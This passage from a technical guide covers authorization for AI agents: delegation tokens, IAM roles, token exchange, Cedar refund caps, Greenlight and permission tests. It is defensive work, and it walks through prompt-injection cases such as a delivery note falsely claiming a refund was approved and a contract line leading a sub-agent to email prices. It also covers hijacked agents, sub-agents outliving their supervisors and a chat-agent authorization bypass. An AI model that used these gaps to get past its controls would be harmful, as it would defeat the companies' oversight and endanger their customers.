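Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked for similar protections in existing software. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area, so they have an interest in finding gaps. They assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. From four threats (a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent), they derive eight requirements:

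- a record that traces authority back to a person
- permissions that can only narrow at each step
- credentials that work only for their intended holder
- short-lived credentials
- automatic replacement of keys
- revocation that reaches every place where a check happens
- a complete audit trail
- decisions made outside the model

They then examined three agent frameworks and the authorization part of MCP, in their default configurations:

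| Software | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Short-lived credentials, and some others in part |

The result for LangGraph is the best supported, because it comes from a test run in which out-of-scope tool calls went through. The paper also cites a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangGraph and two other toolkits don't check each call's arguments before running it. The ratings for MCP are less reliable, because the paper's two tables differ on key replacement, revocation and audit. Both tables show that MCP does nothing to narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

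None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, but a developer can add one. For example, a LangGraph agent on AgentCore still runs under an IAM role. But if its sub-agents share its runtime, neither LangGraph nor IAM separates their permissions.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a new, narrower token at each delegation and checks it before every tool call. Every delegation goes through the broker, whereas in AgentCap the delegating agent signs the child token itself. The broker rejected 11 direct attacks on its design and all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one unrestricted token.

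The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 follows from the setup, since the sub-agents' tasks needed only one or two actions and the unrestricted token allowed everything. The result shows that the broker enforced its limits, but it doesn't measure how much safer a real company would be. The test had no live model, and its code has not been released. The paper also reports that the broker blocked the confused deputy, but a scope check can only stop misuse outside the delegated authority. If the shop delegated refunds and an injected note asked for one, the broker would allow it.

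### Requests the caller had no right to make

A sub-agent can itself become a confused deputy. Suppose the shop also lets the fraud checker read a table of past payment disputes because it has decided the fraud checker needs it. This breaks the attenuation rule, since the support agent can't read that table. The shop also has a delivery-tracking agent that should see only orders. If that agent is allowed to call the fraud checker, an attacker could trick it into requesting a customer's dispute history. IAM would allow the request, because the fraud checker reads the table under its own role.

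The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for what the caller then asks of it. IAM controls only who can contact the agent. The shop can at least restrict contact with a policy on the fraud checker's runtime that denies every kind of call from any role except `SupportAgentRole`.

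The fraud checker should also return as little as possible. If its code accepts only an order number and returns only "clear" or "suspicious", a caller can't use it to read the dispute table.

Strict attenuation would stop the delivery-tracking agent from using another agent's access to disputes. But it would also require giving the support agent direct access to disputes, as would AWS's rule that a component's role should have no more permissions than its callers.

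### A supervisor misled by its sub-agent

Attenuation limits the permissions passed down a chain, but not the text that comes back up. If `lookup_order` returned the delivery note, the fraud checker would read the buyer's false claim that the support team had approved a refund. It might then tell the support agent that the refund is approved and urgent. The fraud checker can't pay refunds, but the support agent can, and its model would have received the claim from a source that looks more trustworthy than a delivery note.

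A one-word answer leaves no room for injected instructions, but it can still be wrong. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a confidential draft can leave the company. That one word decides whether the data gets out, so they conclude that a system must check the source's authority to make the decision as well as the format of its answer.

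For the shop, it is safest to let the fraud checker block refunds but never authorize them. A result of "suspicious" stops the refund, but `issue_refund` still runs all its checks if the result is "clear". Code in the fraud checker can write the result to a table that `issue_refund` reads, so that it doesn't pass through the support agent's model, which could ignore or change it.

The support agent must not be able to write to that table, or an attacker who controlled the agent could clear the agent's own refunds. The fraud checker therefore needs a permission that its supervisor, the support agent, lacks. Attenuation suits a sub-agent that helps its supervisor, but a sub-agent that checks its supervisor's work needs some authority of its own.

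### Permissions withdrawn during a task

Suppose the shop notices an attack and removes the support agent's access to orders while a fraud check is running. `FraudCheckRole` doesn't change, so the sub-agent keeps reading orders. With AgentCap, revoking the support agent's token would also stop the sub-agent's next call, because the gateway checks the whole chain.

This can remove too much access if several supervisors share a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang's VERA design revokes individual links between agents, so a shared sub-agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it.

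Revocation also can't undo what the sub-agent has already done. It stops future reads, but not the use of data that the sub-agent has already stored or passed on. If a payment request timed out just before the permission was revoked, revocation blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the first request went through. The shop has to check the payment system, and should treat the money as possibly spent until it finds out.

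A related problem arises when several sub-agents share a limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two sub-agents. Each stays within its limit of one, but together they buy two. AgentCap's rule compares each child token only with the parent token, so it wouldn't catch this unless the gateway also counted both purchases against the parent token.

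To prevent this, each agent should reserve part of the shared limit before acting, in a single step that two agents can't both complete. `issue_refund` already does this for each order by checking and updating the refund status in one database request. But a model may respond to a timeout by changing the request or using another tool, so the retry may not match the original call. The shop should therefore tie the reservation to the order, not the wording of the call.

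### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

A customer may close the chat, or the support agent may crash, while the fraud checker is still working. On AgentCore, the fraud checker has its own session and role, independent of the supervisor, so it keeps running, wasting money and reading customer data. A sub-agent left running this way would be worse if it could send emails or change orders, because it might act on a plan the supervisor had already dropped.

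The supervisor's code can end the sub-agent's session if the supervisor's role has the `bedrock-agentcore:StopRuntimeSession` permission. A crashed supervisor can't do that, so the shop needs a time limit that works without the supervisor. AgentCap's tokens provide one, because a child token can't expire later than its parent. With IAM, the shop can set a maximum lifetime for sub-agent sessions and give the sub-agent credentials that expire soon after the task should end. If a sub-agent takes actions that have effects outside the shop, its code should also confirm that the task is still active before each action.

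### Whether fine-grained delegation is worth it

Narrow permissions for every task take work to set up and can obstruct the task. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that tokens suit agents poorly because their contents are fixed once issued, while an agent may attempt an action that nobody listed. If a coding agent working for a developer passes work to a ticketing agent, the delegation would need several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li propose checking delegation at the time of each request instead, using a graph of the relationships among users, agents and resources. A link in the graph can have a condition, such as expiring after 10 seconds. Limits apply to resources rather than to a full list of actions, so an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets.

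This objection is strongest against long-lived tokens with broad permissions. AgentCap avoids much of it by issuing a new token for each proposed call and checking whether that token has been revoked when the agent uses it. Someone still has to list the tools and permitted purposes in advance.

When a sub-agent's needs are unknown at the start, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the work in stages. The fraud checker could begin with one customer's orders. If the delivery address looks suspicious, it could ask for other orders sent to the same address, and a fixed rule or an employee would decide whether to grant the request. Zhou and Zhang also recommend looking for a less intrusive plan before granting more access. A company might analyze records on its own systems instead of sending them to an outside service.

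Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who constantly receive approval requests may start granting them without checking. They suggest standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and temporary, tightly limited ones for tasks with serious consequences. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

Delay is a weaker objection. AgentCap took a median of 0.15 milliseconds to check a three-level chain, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 0.003 milliseconds per decision, while a call to a model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. These measurements leave out network delays in a real deployment, but those would usually be small compared with the model call. But Tomašev and colleagues expect noticeable delays from more elaborate methods, such as cryptographic proof that a sub-agent did its work correctly.

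The larger drawbacks are maintenance and blocked work. Someone has to write the policies, protect the signing keys and keep the broker running. Even without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 3 to 12 percentage points. Its policy analyzer also detected two conflicting rules in a customer-service policy that prevented any agent from getting permission to delete a customer.

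A separate fixed role is enough to start with for the shop's fraud checker, because its task is the same each time and it reads data but can't move money. Reduced sessions become worthwhile when a sub-agent handles sensitive data for many customers. Token chains make more sense when sub-agents pass work on to others, or when a supervisor creates sub-agents at runtime.

They would also be useful between companies, but that is harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that a company can control every agent in its own system but loses that control once its agents work with those of other organizations. The shop can correct `FraudCheckRole`, but not the role of a bank's agent. AgentCap doesn't yet cover this case, and its paper lists secure delegation between independently run agents as future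 work.

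## Tying each call to the user and the task

Even if each agent has its own role, many users share that role, so a database can identify the role but not the person asking. `lookup_order` can compensate by checking who owns an order, because it has one narrow job. Such checks are harder to write for an agent that answers open-ended questions about all of a company's records.

According to Teleport, a company that sells access-control software, functions on AgentCore don't receive the user's identity by default, so all users share one role. A company using AgentCore then has to either give that role too much access or leave some users with too little, and its logs show only the role, not the user behind each call.

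### The user, the agent and the task

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a company whose sales and finance employees ask the same agent about customers. Sales needs contracts, pricing strategies and pipeline data, while finance needs invoices, payment records and financial reports. The agent must be able to read all of these, so its own permissions can't stop one department from seeing the other's data.

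For each request, the agent should be able to do only what three sets have in common:

allowed = U(user) ∩ A(agent) ∩ T(task)

U is what the user may do, A is what the company lets the agent do for anyone, and T is what the task requires. Suppose Leila works in sales and Tomas in finance. Each can read and edit their own department's records, but the agent may only read.

| Request | U | A | T | Allowed |
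|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila asks for the Harbor Hotels contract | Read and edit sales records | Read all records | Read that contract | Read that contract |
| Tomas asks for the same contract | Read and edit finance records | Read all records | Read that contract | Nothing |
| Tomas asks which Harbor Hotels invoices are overdue | Read and edit finance records | Read all records | Read that customer's invoices and payments | Read those invoices and payments |

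Each set blocks access that the other two would allow. Without U, Tomas would get the contract. Without A, the agent could edit the contract because Leila can. Without T, an instruction hidden in the contract could make the agent open every pricing strategy in the sales department, since Leila is allowed to read them all.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote on November 23 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs will require fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). A company can write down U and A in advance. T is harder to specify beforehand because the model often works out what a task requires while doing it.

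### From sign-in to the agent

AWS's design for the two departments starts with the user's sign-in:

1. Leila signs in through Amazon Cognito, AWS's sign-in service. Other identity providers, such as Okta, would also work.
2. A small Lambda function adds her department to two signed tokens. The access token gets it as a claim, which is a statement inside the token. The ID token also gets it in a format that AWS can turn into a session tag.
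3. The chat application sends her question to AgentCore with both tokens.
4. AgentCore checks the access token's signature, expiry time and issuer, and confirms that the department is sales or finance. If any check fails, it rejects the request before the agent's code runs.
5. AgentCore issues a workload access token, which binds Leila's identity to the agent's. The agent can use this token only with AgentCore's own services.

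The rest of the design relies on the department in Cognito, so employees must not be able to edit that value themselves. The fourth step keeps out the warehouse staff but lets in both Leila and Tomas. What separates them depends on where the agent looks for data:

| Data | What limits the agent | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records in DynamoDB | Credentials tagged with the department | IAM |
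| Documents in a Bedrock knowledge base | A filter on each search | The agent's code |
| Records in Salesforce, an outside sales system | A token for the individual user | Salesforce |

### Customer records

The agent's execution role has no access to the customer table. For each request, the agent sends Leila's ID token to AWS's Security Token Service (STS) and asks to assume a role that all users share. STS checks the token's signature, expiry time and issuer, as well as its audience, meaning the application for which Cognito issued it. The agent then gets credentials that last 15 minutes and have the session tag `department` set to `Sales`. The shared role needs a policy statement like this one, adapted from AWS's example:

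```
{
  "Sid": "ReadOwnDepartment",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Resource":
    "arn:aws:dynamodb:us-east-1:444444444444:table/CustomerRecords",
  "Action": ["dynamodb:Query", "dynamodb:GetItem"],
  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
      "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["${aws:PrincipalTag/department}"]
    }
  }
}
```

DynamoDB groups records by a partition key, which in this table is the department. `dynamodb:LeadingKeys` contains the partition keys in a request, and the condition requires them to match the session's tag. If injected text makes the model query finance invoices during Leila's session, IAM denies the request. The agent's code can't change the tag, because STS takes it from the token that Cognito signed.

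According to AWS, if the role's trust policy doesn't allow `sts:TagSession`, STS silently drops the tag and every query fails. That mistake exposes no data, but adding `dynamodb:Scan` to the list of actions would let everyone who can use the role read both departments' records. A scan reads the whole table without specifying a key, and `ForAllValues` is true when there are no values to compare.

AWS writes that even a compromised agent can't bypass this design. That holds for an agent misled by text, but it is less true if an attacker can run code in the agent's virtual machine, because the agent holds Leila's ID token while it works for her. The STS request that exchanges the token for credentials, `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, requires no AWS credentials. STS checks who the user is, but nothing in this step proves which agent sent the request. Anyone who copied the token could therefore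 make the same request from another computer until the token expired, though they would get only sales records.

The design also separates access only by department, so Leila's question about one contract gives the agent 15 minutes of access to every sales record in the table. Limiting a session to one person's records requires a table key that includes that person's ID. The shop's `Orders` table uses the order number as its key, so the shop would have to reorganize the table before IAM could restrict a session to one customer's orders.

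### Documents

Each document in the knowledge base has a companion file that labels it with a department. When Leila asks a question, the agent's code reads the department from her access token and adds a filter to the search, so the search returns only sales documents.

IAM can't check this filter. AWS acknowledges that `bedrock:Retrieve`, the permission to search, has no condition key for the filter's content. If a developer forgets the filter in one search, or lets the model supply the department as a tool argument, Leila can get finance documents. The code should always set the filter from the validated token.

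For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department, with IAM policies that control access to each one. This separation only helps if the agent searches with credentials tied to the user. If the agent's execution role can search all the knowledge bases, its code still determines which one is used to answer Leila's question.

### Salesforce and token exchange

Salesforce doesn't use IAM, so the agent needs a token that Salesforce accepts. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application limited access to another, offers several ways to get one:

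| Method | Whose access the token carries | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Client credentials | A service account's | Data that everyone in the company may see |
| Authorization code | The user's, after the user consents in a browser | Services that need each user's consent |
| On-behalf-of token exchange | The user's, without another prompt | Background work for someone who has already signed in |

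With client credentials, the agent has broad access and must filter the results itself. The authorization-code method avoids that but requires the user to be present to consent. AWS describes using this method for services such as Google, with AgentCore storing the resulting tokens in a vault.

For Salesforce, AWS chose token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defines. A client presents one token and receives a different one:

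1. The agent gives its workload access token to AgentCore Identity, the part of AgentCore that manages credentials, and asks for a Salesforce token.
2. AgentCore Identity checks the user and the agent, retrieves the company's Salesforce client secret, and sends Leila's identity to Salesforce as the `subject_token`.
3. Salesforce validates the token, finds the Salesforce user linked to Leila's Cognito ID, and returns an access token for her.
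4. The agent queries Salesforce with that token. Its query has no department filter, because Salesforce's own sharing rules determine which records Leila may see.

The agent never receives the client secret. It also can't request Tomas's token during Leila's session, because the workload token is bound to Leila.

RFC 8693 has an optional field, `actor_token`, that identifies the party acting on the user's behalf. AWS's setup leaves it empty, so the exchange identifies Leila to Salesforce but not the agent working for her. The sample code also doesn't request specific scopes, which are OAuth's labels for types of access. So if Leila can delete sales records in Salesforce, the company needs to make sure the application's registration there doesn't let the agent delete them too.

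### Employees' own AWS permissions

For employees, AWS also offers trusted identity propagation. According to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview*, one AWS service passes the user's identity to another, such as the data warehouse Redshift, which applies the permissions assigned to that user. An administrator can then grant access to data by employee or group.

Conversely, when a coding agent runs on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's own credentials, AWS identifies the engineer but not the agent. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, used a recent extension of the feature to distinguish the agent from the engineer in AWS's logs. An identity provider adds claims to the user's token recording whether an agent is acting, which agent it is, and which session it is in. This information comes from variables that coding agents set when they launch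 a tool, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.

Steele notes that agents generally don't try to hide. But a hijacked agent might, and without the label, its requests would look like the engineer's. The label helps trace the deletion of a storage bucket, but a policy that denies dangerous actions only to labeled agents would be easy to evade.

### Forwarding the user's token unchanged

Sending Leila's access token to every service the agent uses would be simpler than setting up a token exchange, and each service could still identify her, but every recipient would hold a token that also worked at the others. An attacker who compromised a calendar tool could then use Leila's token to read contracts.

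The services would also have to accept tokens meant for another application, which means giving up the audience check. The agent could do everything the token allowed Leila to do, and the logs would show only her name. MCP's authorization rules forbid a server from forwarding the token it received from a client to another service, largely for these reasons.

A token exchange produces a token that only Salesforce accepts, so someone who steals it can't use it to access the customer table. AWS's database step is less secure because it passes the original ID token to the agent.

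### OAuth scopes and authority drift

A token for the right service can still allow the wrong call. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven things: the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. A standard OAuth scope, such as `contracts.read`, covers only the operation and the type of target. It can't limit the agent to the Harbor Hotels contract, or to reading it once for Leila's current question.

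Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, allows a token request to include more detail, such as a payment's amount and recipient. Both sides have to support it, and someone has to know those details when the agent requests the token. The extension doesn't record which text led the model to make the call.

Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents create opportunities for "authority to drift" because they may have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials. Suppose Leila asks for a summary of contracts due for renewal. The agent gives the writing to a sub-agent that also drafts customer emails and has a token with the `email.send` scope. The sub-agent finds a line in a contract asking for prompt notice of any price change and emails the customer the new prices. Although Leila asked only for a summary, every token is valid and every scope covers its call.

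Tokens that narrow at each step, like AgentCap's, would prevent this if the first token had excluded email. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking two separate records whenever an agent calls a tool. One shows who delegated what to whom, and the other where the information came from. In Leila's case, the first would show that she never delegated sending email, and the second that the idea of sending it came from a contract. Her company would need a check that could use both records when the agent makes the call.

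### A refund cap at the gateway

AgentCore can check each call outside the agent's code. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) introduced Policy, a feature that blocks unauthorized actions while the agent is running. Developers write its rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, and the gateway evaluates them before forwarding a call.

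Suppose the shop builds an agent for its support staff, with a tool called `goodwill_refund` that compensates customers for late parcels. `issue_refund` calculates the amount from the shop's records, but here an employee decides on it, so the tool needs an amount as an argument. This rule caps it at $50:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___goodwill_refund",
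  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:gateway/STAFF_GATEWAY_ID"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "Support" &&
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 5000
};
```

The first part limits the rule to users who sign in with a web token, to one tool, and to one gateway. The shop added the tool to the gateway under the name `Refunds`. The `when` part checks the department claim in the user's token and the amount the model filled in. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, much as in IAM. Here, Cedar allows refunds of up to $50 and blocks larger ones, whatever the model has read.

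This rule combines parts of U and A because it checks both the employee's department and what the agent may do. It applies only to calls that go through the gateway, so the function's own policy must still block all other calls.

A similar rule can restrict who receives an email by testing `context.input.recipient like "*@shop.example"`. The asterisk matches any text, so if the email tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, `thief@elsewhere.example,ana@shop.example` also passes. The tool should accept one address per call or, for messages to customers, look up the address in the shop's records.

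### Human approval

A Cedar rule allows or denies a call immediately and can't hold it for a person's approval. For goodwill refunds above $50, the shop could give the agent a tool that only files a request. An employee would then see the order, amount and recipient from the shop's records and approve the payment under their own login. The agent would have no permission to call the function that issues the refund.

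An approval should cover only the exact values approved, work once and expire soon. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for $60 and then submit $600.

Approvals slow agents down. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users think constant review defeats the purpose of automation. But Garman argues that agents still need checks. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports his calculation that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the job, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

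Most of an agent's errors are less serious than that because someone can correct them, as with a badly worded summary. The shop can therefore require approval only for the few steps that are costly and hard to undo, such as large payments, and use rules for the rest.

### Many small calls

The $50 cap applies to each call, so the gateway would permit a hijacked agent to issue 40 refunds of $50, for a total loss of $2,000. With a cap of *c* per call, the loss from *n* calls can reach *n* × *c*.

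Reading data has the same problem. Leila may read any sales contract, so an agent that opens 3,000 of them one at a time can copy the whole collection without breaking a rule. Permitted calls to different tools can also cause harm when combined. For example, an agent might read a confidential price list with one permitted call and email the prices to an approved customer with the next.

Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulated effects "aggregation bounds" and count them among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. A rule that checks only the current call can't enforce them, so something outside the agent has to keep a record of earlier calls. For example, `goodwill_refund` could reserve money from a daily budget before each payment. With a budget of $200 per employee, only four of the 40 refunds would go through.

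An attacker using ten employees' accounts could still take $2,000 a day, so the shop might add a limit for the whole tool. If that limit is too low, it will block legitimate refunds the day after a storm delays hundreds of parcels. Money is easy to add up, but it is much harder to decide when an agent has read too many contracts, or when several harmless facts together reveal a secret.

*AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that AWS has started to address this with Dogwood, which adds stateful authorization for agents. A stateful decision can depend on what happened before the current call.

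### IAM for Agents

IAM for Agents, which AWS announced on December 1, 2026, concerns the A in the formula. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* presents AWS's separate identities for agents as an alternative to letting them use an employee's permissions. AWS says the aim is to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for", as quoted by KBY Technologies.

Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* gives the most technical detail. It doesn't use the name IAM for Agents, but it describes an AWS preview with the same purpose:

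- AWS assigns an identity to each agent or other program, based on information from the service that runs it.
- The identities distinguish agents that share one IAM role.
- Companies can test the identities in access policies and find them in CloudTrail.
- Agents can prove their identity to outside services with web tokens or certificates that follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software.
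- The preview works with AgentCore and with Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), AWS's service for running containers.

If this is the same product, the new identities supplement existing roles. Two agents that share a role would still have the same permissions until someone wrote a policy that gave them different ones. The shop's narrow roles would remain useful, and the new identities could help most where separate roles are impractical.

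It is less clear what happens to sub-agents that run inside their supervisor's program, because AgentCore can most easily confirm the identity of a whole runtime. A team with such sub-agents should find out how AWS separates them before relying on the feature.

AWS also previewed IAM Credential Broker, which lets agents use outside applications on a user's behalf, within that user's existing permissions. The token exchange with Salesforce has the same purpose, but Biometric Update doesn't explain how the two relate.

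### Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS announced the same day, checks agents' actions against rules that a company writes in ordinary language. It translates the rules into a mathematical form, then checks the actions using automated reasoning, which proves statements by logic. AWS has used automated reasoning for years in other services, including IAM Access Analyzer.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight denies actions by default and checks every tool call, either at an AgentCore gateway or in a separate component called Strands Box. Both are outside the model, so injected text can't switch off a rule.

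Greenlight also drafts rules. Mzekandaba reports that it bases them on a company's procedures and security standards, and on how its agents have behaved before. Developers can start by typing "govern my agent" in AWS's coding tool Kiro, or in Claude Code or Codex with a plugin. Relying on past behavior is risky because an agent that has always read more data than it needs could get a rule that lets it continue. A person should review each drafted rule before it takes effect.

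Greenlight also checks for gaps and conflicts between rules, including combinations of access that could let an agent take an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). For example, it could catch an agent that can both read confidential prices and email customers, a combination that a person reading each permission separately might miss.

Greenlight's proof begins only after it has translated the rule, so Garman's claim at AWS's conference that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" is too strong. If the shop writes, "Refunds over $50 need approval," it might mean $50 per customer per day, while the translated rule tests the amount of each call. Greenlight could then prove that the agent never breaks the translated rule, and the 40 refunds would still go through. KBY Technologies makes the more general point that a system can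 consistently enforce the wrong rule.

Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible call, not only those someone thought to try. The shop should still test the translated rules on examples such as the 40 refunds, to see whether the rules match what it meant.

As of early December 2026, these products were at different stages:

| Product | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in AgentCore | Announced in December 2025 | How to limit totals across many calls |
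| IAM for Agents | Preview | Price, release date, treatment of sub-agents in one program |
| IAM Credential Broker | Preview | How it relates to AgentCore's token exchange |
| Greenlight | Preview | Price, release date, support for several agents working together |

KBY Technologies found no prices or release dates for IAM for Agents or Greenlight in the announcements, and Pogorelec reports that support for multiple agents is still planned. The shop can try both, but its refund limits should not depend on them yet.

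### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra directory already holds a company's employees and applications, and Entra Agent ID adds a type of identity for agents. An administrator or developer creates a template, called a blueprint, and derives individual agent identities from it. The credentials belong to the blueprint, so the individual agents have no passwords of their own. An agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of a signed-in user.

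This makes it easier to apply the same rules to employees and agents, because both are in one directory. It also means that a mistake in managing agents can affect other identities. Agent identities build on Entra's service principals, which are the identities of applications in a company's directory. (AWS uses the same term for its own services.)

The security company Silverfort found that Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role, meant for managing agents, let people become owners of the service principals of applications that had nothing to do with agents. An owner can add a new credential to an application and sign in as that application, with all its permissions. If one of those applications could manage the whole directory, someone with the role could have taken over the organization's accounts. Microsoft has since blocked people with the role from taking ownership of non-agent applications.

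This attack would have worked even if every agent had its own well-limited identity, because it went through the person who managed the identities. On AWS, `iam:PassRole` carries a similar risk. A company that uses either system should therefore check what its agent administrators can change, including things that aren't agents.

Many companies will have agents on both clouds. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that these companies will need to govern their agents together instead of through each vendor's separate controls, and that the industry hasn't fully solved this. A signed token can carry Leila's department from one cloud to another, but each cloud has its own rules for what an agent may do with it.

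## Testing, logging and revoking access

The shop has written policies for its agent, functions, sub-agent and cross-account role. A policy can look right and still allow too much, so before launch the shop should make calls that ought to fail and check that they do.

### Why a test in the chat window proves little

If a tester asks the support agent to refund a stranger's order and the model refuses in text without calling `issue_refund`, IAM has no request to evaluate and the logs contain no denied call. The same model might comply if the request were worded differently or if it had read an injected note. CoreBreak attackers bypassed the model altogether, as would anyone with stolen credentials.

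If the model calls the tool and IAM denies the request, the agent will probably apologize in much the same words as if it had never made the call, so a denied call is hard to recognize from the chat. Chat tests help the shop find out how easily text can mislead the agent, but to test permissions, the shop has to send requests directly to the API.

Amazon Quick, AWS's business intelligence service with built-in AI agents, enforced a block on its chat agents only in its interface. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) describes how Jason Kao, founder of Fog Security, disabled every chat-agent feature for a whole Quick account and then signed in as a non-administrator. When Kao sent a question straight to the chat endpoint, the default agent answered it.

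The original report, jcow's *QuickSight Authorization Bypass* (2026), adds that fresh credentials gave the same result, so an outdated session wasn't the cause. Under the same settings, a neighboring endpoint used to search for agents correctly returned a 401 error. Anyone who tested only that endpoint would have concluded the block worked.

Administrators had no other way to block the chat agents, because IAM policies and service control policies don't apply to them. Fog Security reported the flaw on March 4, 2026, and AWS finished fixing it on March 12. The same request now returns a 401 error with the code `AGENT_ACCESS_DENIED`.

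AWS rated the severity as "none", published no advisory and didn't notify customers. It later said that no customer data had been at risk. A low rating is defensible, because the bypass stayed within one account and the default agent's access to data depends on the user's own permissions. But "none" is harder to defend to a company that had disabled the agents for legal reasons and told its auditors it had done so.

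Since August, administrators have also been able to set Amazon Quick to block new AI features at release, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026). They have to configure this themselves and should also test it with direct requests.

### Six calls that must fail

The tests have to run under the right identities, but a tester can't directly assume a role like `FraudCheckRole`, because it trusts only AgentCore. The shop can make a staging copy of its accounts with equivalent policies and deploy a short program there in place of each agent. The program runs under the agent's role and makes the calls without a model.

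| Call that must fail | Policy that should block it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent, whose role may call every function, calls `issue_refund` directly | The deny in the function's policy | Access-denied error for `lambda:InvokeFunction` |
| A role in an unrelated account tries to assume `PaymentsRefundRole` | The trust policy of `PaymentsRefundRole` | Access-denied error for `sts:AssumeRole`, also in the caller's CloudTrail |
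| `LookupOrderRole` tries to assume the bookshop's role with the bike shop's external ID | The trust policy of the bookshop's role | Access-denied error for `sts:AssumeRole`, also in the shop's CloudTrail |
| A program with Leila's sales token queries finance records | The identity-based policy of the role that all users share | Access-denied error for `dynamodb:Query` |
| The fraud checker calls `issue_refund` through the support agent's gateway | The identity-based policy of `FraudCheckRole`, which doesn't allow that gateway | Access-denied error for `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeGateway` |
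| The staff agent requests a goodwill refund of $50.01 | The Cedar rule on the staff gateway | "Tool Execution Denied" in the gateway's log |

The role in the unrelated account needs permission to call `sts:AssumeRole`. Without it, AWS denies the request whatever the trust policy contains, so the denial doesn't show that the trust policy works. The external-ID test has to run under `LookupOrderRole`, because the bookshop's role should reject any other caller whatever external ID it sends.

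The tester should then repeat each call with the one wrong detail corrected, such as the caller, the external ID or the amount, and check that it succeeds. Otherwise, a call that failed because of a typo in an ARN could be mistaken for one that the policy blocked.

The safest way to test `issue_refund` is with an order that nobody has returned. If a policy wrongly lets the call through, the function outputs "No automatic refund is available" and pays nothing. That message means the test has failed, because the request reached the function's code.

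An access denied message can help identify the policy that blocked a call. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains that AWS has been adding the denying policy's ARN to these messages since early 2026. The ARN appears only if the caller is in the same account or organization as the policy. It is included for identity-based policies, session policies, permissions boundaries, service control policies and resource control policies, but not for function policies or trust policies. If a message unexpectedly contains the ARN of a service control policy, that policy blocked the call, and the policy being tested may still be wrong.

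The department test covers only the customer table. IAM can't check the department filter on knowledge-base searches, so the company has to test the agent's code by sending a question with Leila's token and confirming that the search includes the sales filter.

### Testing the refund cap

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* tests a $1,000 cap by sending requests for $500 and $2,000 directly to a gateway. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tried the same amounts on the preview version. In `ENFORCE` mode, a denied call left a "Tool Execution Denied" entry in the gateway's log.

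AgentCore also has a `LOG_ONLY` mode for testing rules without blocking anything. In that mode, the $2,000 refund went through, and its log entries differed from those for the $500 refund only in the amount. The `DENY` decision appeared only in the trace, a separate record of the steps in a request. If a team forgets to switch to `ENFORCE`, the cap won't block any refunds, and the team won't be able to tell from the ordinary log.

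The tests should also include refunds of zero and of a negative amount. AWS's sample rule requires only an amount below 1,000, so a refund of −$500 would satisfy it. The shop's own rule requires a positive amount. For simplicity, AWS's tutorial turns off the gateway's check on callers, and the shop must not copy that setting in production.

### Mitigant's four attack paths

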